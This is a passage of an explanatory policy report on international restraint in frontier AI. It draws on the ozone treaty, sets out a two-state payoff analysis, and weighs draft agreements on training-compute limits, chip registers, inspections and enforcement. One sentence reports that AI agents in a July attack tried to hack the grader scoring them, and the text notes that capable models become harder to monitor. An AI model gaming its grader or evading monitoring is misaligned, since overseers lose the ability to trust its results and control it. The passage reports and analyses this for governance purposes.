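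It may be too early to judge the attack's effect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the ozone hole, whereas OpenAI disclosed the attack less than five months ago. But if Amodei's forecast is even roughly right, 28 months would be too long to wait.

### What AI companies would gain from rules

A cautious AI company falls behind if its rivals carry on. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, soon after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call. A rule that bound every company would remove much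 of this disadvantage. DuPont similarly wanted any CFC agreement to be as broad as possible.

Critics suspect that the calls are self-interested. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning using regulation to serve its own interests. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories keep newcomers out of the market.

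Anthropic's proposals only partly support that charge. Its June framework, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It would apply to Anthropic but exempt most start-ups. The charge fits Amodei's policies on China better. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would directly weaken competitors such as Moonshot, whether or not they improved safety.

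A slower race could also be more profitable. Developers spend enormous sums on a model that a rival may surpass within months. If they all waited longer between releases, each model could earn money for longer. For this reason, agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

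The companies' sacrifices so far have been small. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that even the promise of full access for evaluators has weakened in practice, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. DuPont, by comparison, eventually announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though it could expect to sell its customers a replacement.

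### Looking for a substitute

Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas cooled it, but much of what customers want from frontier AI is harder to separate from what makes it dangerous.

One candidate is narrower AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists but cannot hack a website. Another is a less autonomous general model, which answers questions and drafts work but leaves every action to a person. Customers could also keep using the models they already have.

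These options would preserve much of the benefit in medicine and education, where a person usually checks the result anyway, but less in programming. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and a model that stopped for approval at every step would lose much of its speed. Speed is often the purpose of using AI in war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries.

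A good substitute also reduces the temptation to cheat. Chinese manufacturers went back to CFC-11 partly because it was cheaper, even though legal foaming agents were on sale. A forbidden AI system could have a far larger advantage over a permitted one, so the makers of narrow systems would have a strong reason to break the rules.

A more promising substitute would be an equally capable model that people can reliably monitor. OpenAI wants monitoring to be the main test for passing its first threshold. Such a rule could give companies a commercial reason to invent reliable monitoring, as the ozone treaty seems to have done for new refrigerants. But OpenAI also finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, so it is uncertain whether companies can invent it.

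### Two states and two kinds of danger

Whether a state should hold back if its rival continues depends on whether it fears falling behind more than losing control of AI. Suppose two equal states each choose whether to develop more advanced AI. Continuing adds 2 points to a state's economic growth. If only one continues, it gains 4 more points from its lead and the other loses 4. Each state's advanced system may also escape control, and that risk harms both states equally, wherever the system is.

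The table gives the payoff to one of the states, and the numbers are invented. In the first case, each system lowers each state's expected payoff by 2 points, so losing the race is the main danger. In the second, the reduction is 10 points.

| This state's choice and its rival's | Main danger is losing the race | Any advanced system endangers everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It continues, rival holds back | 2 + 4 − 2 = **4** | 2 + 4 − 10 = **−4** |
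| It holds back, rival continues | −4 − 2 = **−6** | −4 − 10 = **−14** |
| Both continue | 2 − 4 = **−2** | 2 − 20 = **−18** |

In the first case, each state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 instead of −6 if the rival continues. Both states therefore continue and get −2, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise of restraint is worth little without proof that it is being kept.

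In the second case, a state should hold back whatever its rival does, because 0 beats −4 if the rival holds back and −14 beats −18 if it does not. The United States was in this position with CFCs. Holding back becomes the better choice when the expected loss from a state's own system exceeds 6 points, the sum of 2 points from growth and the 4 at stake in the race.

The second case assumes that a second dangerous system does as much harm as the first. But if one uncontrolled system would already ruin everybody, another might add only 3 points of expected damage. If both states continued, each would then get 2 − 13 = −11, which is better than the −14 from holding back alone. Each state now does best by copying its rival, so both holding back and both continuing are stable outcomes, as in Barrett's model of the ozone trade bans. An agreement could work without either state having to act against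 its own interest, if each could see what the other was doing.

American policy fits the first case. Trump predicted "a winner and a loser" at the signing of the September accord, and probably no second place. The second case fits Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei shares some of both fears, which explains why he wants both to slow down and to restrict China's access to chips.

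A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a company built two generations of models a year, a 90-day wait for each could delay it by up to six months a year. A six-month lead would then last about a year, unless China also slowed down or chip controls held it back. Those controls make a temporary American slowdown safer, but they make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown is for everyone's benefit.

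### Whether the incentives could change

The comparison with ozone is weakest on military and economic power. A country that keeps developing AI may gain a lead over those that stop, whereas a country that kept its CFCs only had cheaper refrigerators, which threatened nobody. Better evidence of danger may not solve this problem, because evidence that AI can do great harm is also evidence that it is a powerful weapon, while the ozone hole gave nobody a reason to want more CFCs. Bessent, for example, argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

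The best reply is that developers gain no power from a system they cannot control. The agents in the July attack also tried to hack the grader that was scoring them, so they were working against OpenAI as well as outsiders. More evidence that developers cannot control their systems, rather than just evidence that AI is powerful, should move governments towards the second column of the table. Governments changed their minds about ozone too, as the United States did between 1982 and 1987.

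This reply shows that mutual restraint could become rational, which is a good reason to keep the incident channel open and develop ways to check compliance. But it does not establish that either government already sees AI this way, and the United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

It is also unclear how much the positions of people calling for a slowdown depend on China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, the main problem is trust and verification. If not, he would oppose a pause even with a perfect agreement with China, because he also believes that companies can build advanced AI safely and that its benefits are too large to give up.

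## Proposed international agreements on AI chips and training

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development, but researchers have drafted agreements that they could sign. The most detailed, a draft treaty published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, would stop everyone from training more powerful general-purpose models. AI governance researchers Haydn Belfield and Robert Trager have proposed looser arrangements that would let countries keep developing frontier AI if they regulated it properly.

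### A treaty to stop large training runs

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. The treaty would let people keep using these models but not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

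Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. A data centre can now rent about 47 times that much computing power to Chinese companies without an American licence. Owners would keep their chips, though a small company might have to use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members could cap world production to stop anyone from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

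Members of the agreement could normally buy chips from one another, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule for machines is stricter because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave with it, whereas chips are useful for only a few years.

The draft also restricts the design of better AI chips, as well as research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

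An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. If a country broke the rules, members would start with measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could seize its chips, or sabotage or bomb its data centres.

### What the clauses borrow

| Clause in the draft | Closest match in the ozone treaty | Closest match in the missile regime |
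|---|---|---|
| Adjustable limit on training | Production limits and the adjustment procedure | None |
| Presumption of denial for chip sales to non-members | Article 4's trade bans | Presumption of denial for Category I items |
| Stricter rule for chipmaking machines | Ban on new public money for exports that help non-parties make the chemicals | Ban on selling production facilities |
| Chip register and inspections | National reports, with visits only by invitation | None |
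| Restrictions on research | None | Controls on technical knowledge, except basic research |
| Military action against violators | None | None |

The proposed treaty's clause on chip sales borrows its wording from the Missile Technology Control Regime and its incentive to join from the Montreal Protocol. A country that has been refused missile technology gains no right to buy it by joining the missile regime, but a country that joined the proposed treaty and accepted inspections would gain the right to buy chips. If the United States and China were both members, a country outside the treaty would have almost nobody to buy advanced chips from.

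Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors but might be unable to join an agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its approach to nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors. The Montreal Protocol is another useful precedent because it exempts non-parties that comply with its rules from its trade restrictions.

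Scher and colleagues draw mainly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for inspections. They cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default as a precedent for secrecy in research. They acknowledge that precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let frontier training continue. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its frontier developers, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. Belfield compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also resembles Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, because a country that was denied chips could gain access by changing its conduct.

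Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying countries. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, Trager (2026) develops the idea into a proposal for a standards body that governments could set up within months. The main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and it now has 40 members. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks often stop doing business in blacklisted countries.

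An AI body would likewise assess governments rather than companies. Its standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety tests and demand strict supervision of AI systems that develop their successors. Members could refuse to sell chips, cloud computing or the best models to countries that failed the assessment, and could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through those countries. Businesses that rent out computing power would report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments, according to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*.

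Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating the task force's standards, made a similar case in Fortune (2026). Wagman argued that the standards changed behaviour on a large scale, without decades of treaty ratification, because they covered enough countries to make evasion costly.

Much of the economic cost of being blacklisted comes from banks' dependence on the dollar. They avoid blacklisted countries partly because they fear enormous fines and losing the relationships they need to clear dollar payments. An AI body without the United States could not make a comparable threat. Trager thinks it would still be worth creating, because American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep access to buyers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. That may work for sales to Europe, but Taiwan seems very unlikely to withhold chips from American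 companies, because it relies on American military support.

Trager points out that anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards by reading its laws. Enforcement is harder to check. Factories in Shandong were making CFC-11 years after China banned it, so someone reading only China's laws would have found nothing wrong.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol tried to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, but gave up because customs officers could not identify those goods. Trager's proposed import ban would not require testing each product, because it would depend on where the maker operates. But a company could still hide a forbidden supplier behind an intermediary, as chip smugglers do.

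### Checking compliance

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit the development and use of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* replies that nobody could inspect companies across China. China might refuse inspectors, and the United States would then have no reason to sign. If China admitted them, the inspectors would have difficulty working out what the chips were doing.

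The table summarises how ready the methods are, based mainly on the assessment by Scher and colleagues in late 2025.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Largely ready for sites with 10,000 or more chips |
| Where the small clusters are | Sales records, police searches, whistleblowers | Uncertain at 1,000 chips, difficult below 100 |
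| Whether declared chips have moved | Visits, cameras, tamper-evident seals | Ready, and routine in nuclear inspections |
| Whether chips are training a model or running one | Slow links between chips, repeating declared work | Partly ready, but new training methods could defeat it |
| What distant chips are doing | Tamper-resistant devices in the chips | Not ready against a capable state |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers | Weak against small groups |

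The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Similar equipment could show that chips had not left a building.

Distinguishing training a model from running it is harder. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange much more data for training. Inspectors could therefore require cables too slow for training but fast enough for running a finished model. They could also make operators declare each job, then repeat some to check that the results match. The draft restricts research into training across scattered chips partly because a method that tolerated slow links would make training possible despite the cables.

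Devices built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study estimating that versions able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. A year later, they knew of no significant progress. Refitting existing chips might take another year or two, provided inspectors already knew where the chips were. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore have to put inspectors on site or keep some chips switched off.

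The draft's riskiest assumption is that existing models are safe to leave running. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. Since then, AI has taken over much of the programming at leading laboratories. They accept that once models can substantially automate AI research, governments must control their use as well as their training, but they do not know how difficult that would be. Inspectors can identify a training run that exceeds a limit by counting operations, but to monitor the use of a permitted model, they would have to understand what it was working on.

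### A limit that loosens every year

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To stay equally strict, a limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years and a 27th after three. DeepSeek-V3, which they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. If the compute needed fell at the estimated rate, a developer could have matched its ability within the proposed limit by August 2026.

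The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of progress made before AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, so the current rate may be higher. The next table shows how much the rate matters. The last column gives the time that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need to reach the new limit. They would need two years to reach the original limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Total fall after three years | Equally strict limit after three years | Time for sixteen H100s to reach it |
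|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3 months |
| Threefold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 27 days |
| Fivefold | 125-fold | 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 6 days |

In the last case, the ban would cover some training runs that the original rules allowed without permission. A single invention can also reduce the necessary compute faster than the average rate. The same 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

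Members would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters. At the threefold annual rate, the limit would fall within three years from sixteen H100s to less than one, and inspectors would have to track individual chips. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

The draft's technical staff would test newly trained models to see how much ability a given amount of compute produced. Their director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore let the limit weaken by not approving changes. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by setting dates for cuts in advance. An AI treaty could similarly lower its limit every year unless the council agreed otherwise. The schedule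 would depend on a guess about the rate of progress, but a veto could no longer block every reduction.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that lowers compute requirements. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute cannot hold for decades if algorithms keep improving.

Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a completely new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. AI systems that do research are a further problem, because inspectors cannot interview them or follow their careers.

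The restriction would also reverse the missile regime's exemption for basic research, because the draft permits practical applications and restricts some of the most fundamental work. The line between the two would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model might also make a general-purpose model cheaper.

Scher and colleagues reply that a ban could work without catching everyone, because most researchers want lawful jobs and depend on funding and publication. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments. The biologists gave up particular experiments, however, while many AI researchers would have to give up the central aim of their work.

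### Enforcement and the power of two states

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, questions whether the United States would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that China was honouring it. To address this, the draft would require a country to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, with up to twenty such inspections per country a year.

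The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by having both governments gather their own intelligence and by protecting whistleblowers, including with asylum abroad. A veto would also look suspicious, but the other government would still have to decide how to respond without proof of a violation.

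Force is a doubtful way to enforce an agreement between nuclear powers. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat might deter a smaller country from building a secret data centre, but it would be far less believable against the United States or China. The draft also lets a member act on "credible evidence" before the council reviews its decision, which could give a government an excuse for an attack it already wanted to make. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a public explanation and forbidding permanent occupation.

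Other countries would have little control over the treaty, which they could not amend, and they could not train models as capable as those American and Chinese companies already had. The Dossier objects to giving an international committee so much discretion over technology. Trager's standards body would also give the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though both countries would have to follow its rules.

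Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would concentrate power even more, because they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to someone who expects the makers of superintelligence to control it, but anyone who expects AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology would see only the agreement's new powers of inspection and punishment.

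### What countries would get for holding back

The draft mostly offers members permission to buy chips, run existing models and ask for exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. An early stage of the plan also includes shared computing resources, so that countries would not each need a full AI programme. Trager would offer compliant countries advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

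Neither proposal has a detailed equivalent of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. The fund can calculate the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can calculate what a country loses by giving up a future AI industry it might never have built. A simpler design would promise each member a fixed amount of computing time or access to approved models.

Access to online models is the easiest benefit to withdraw, which helps enforce the agreement but leaves the recipient dependent. Governments that saw the US government cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 may prefer chips in their own country. Chips are harder to withdraw if the country leaves the agreement, unless they can be reliably disabled.

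Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a group of 38 countries that China announced in 2026 to support AI in developing countries. Poorer countries would have less reason to accept Western conditions if China supplied enough computing power through this group. The group could also distribute the benefits of an agreement on limits if China joined one.

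### How an agreement would end

A limit on AI should change if researchers learn to build more powerful systems safely, but earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to change it. Finke examined nine treaties, including the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how one country could leave. This mattered little for the Montreal Protocol, since nobody expected CFCs to become safe.

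Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until AI safety research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that its methods worked. Finke points out that governments might disagree with an expert panel about which risks mattered. A fixed expiry date is easier to verify, but the limits would end whether or not the danger had passed, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The agreement would run for a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to set conditions for resuming development once the period ended.

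Countries would also want to be able to withdraw if an outsider began to catch up. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest-built frontier data centre took roughly that long, and an outsider might overtake members during a longer wait. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face military action afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

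The two proposals differ on withdrawal. Finke wants countries to remain free to respond to a rival, since governments may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot leave, whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent a country from restarting the race by leaving. Their terms would be safer if everyone obeyed them, but a government that has decided to leave has little reason to hand over its chips first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite years of sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries. Both governments would have to accept that a rival could shut down some of their most valuable computers.
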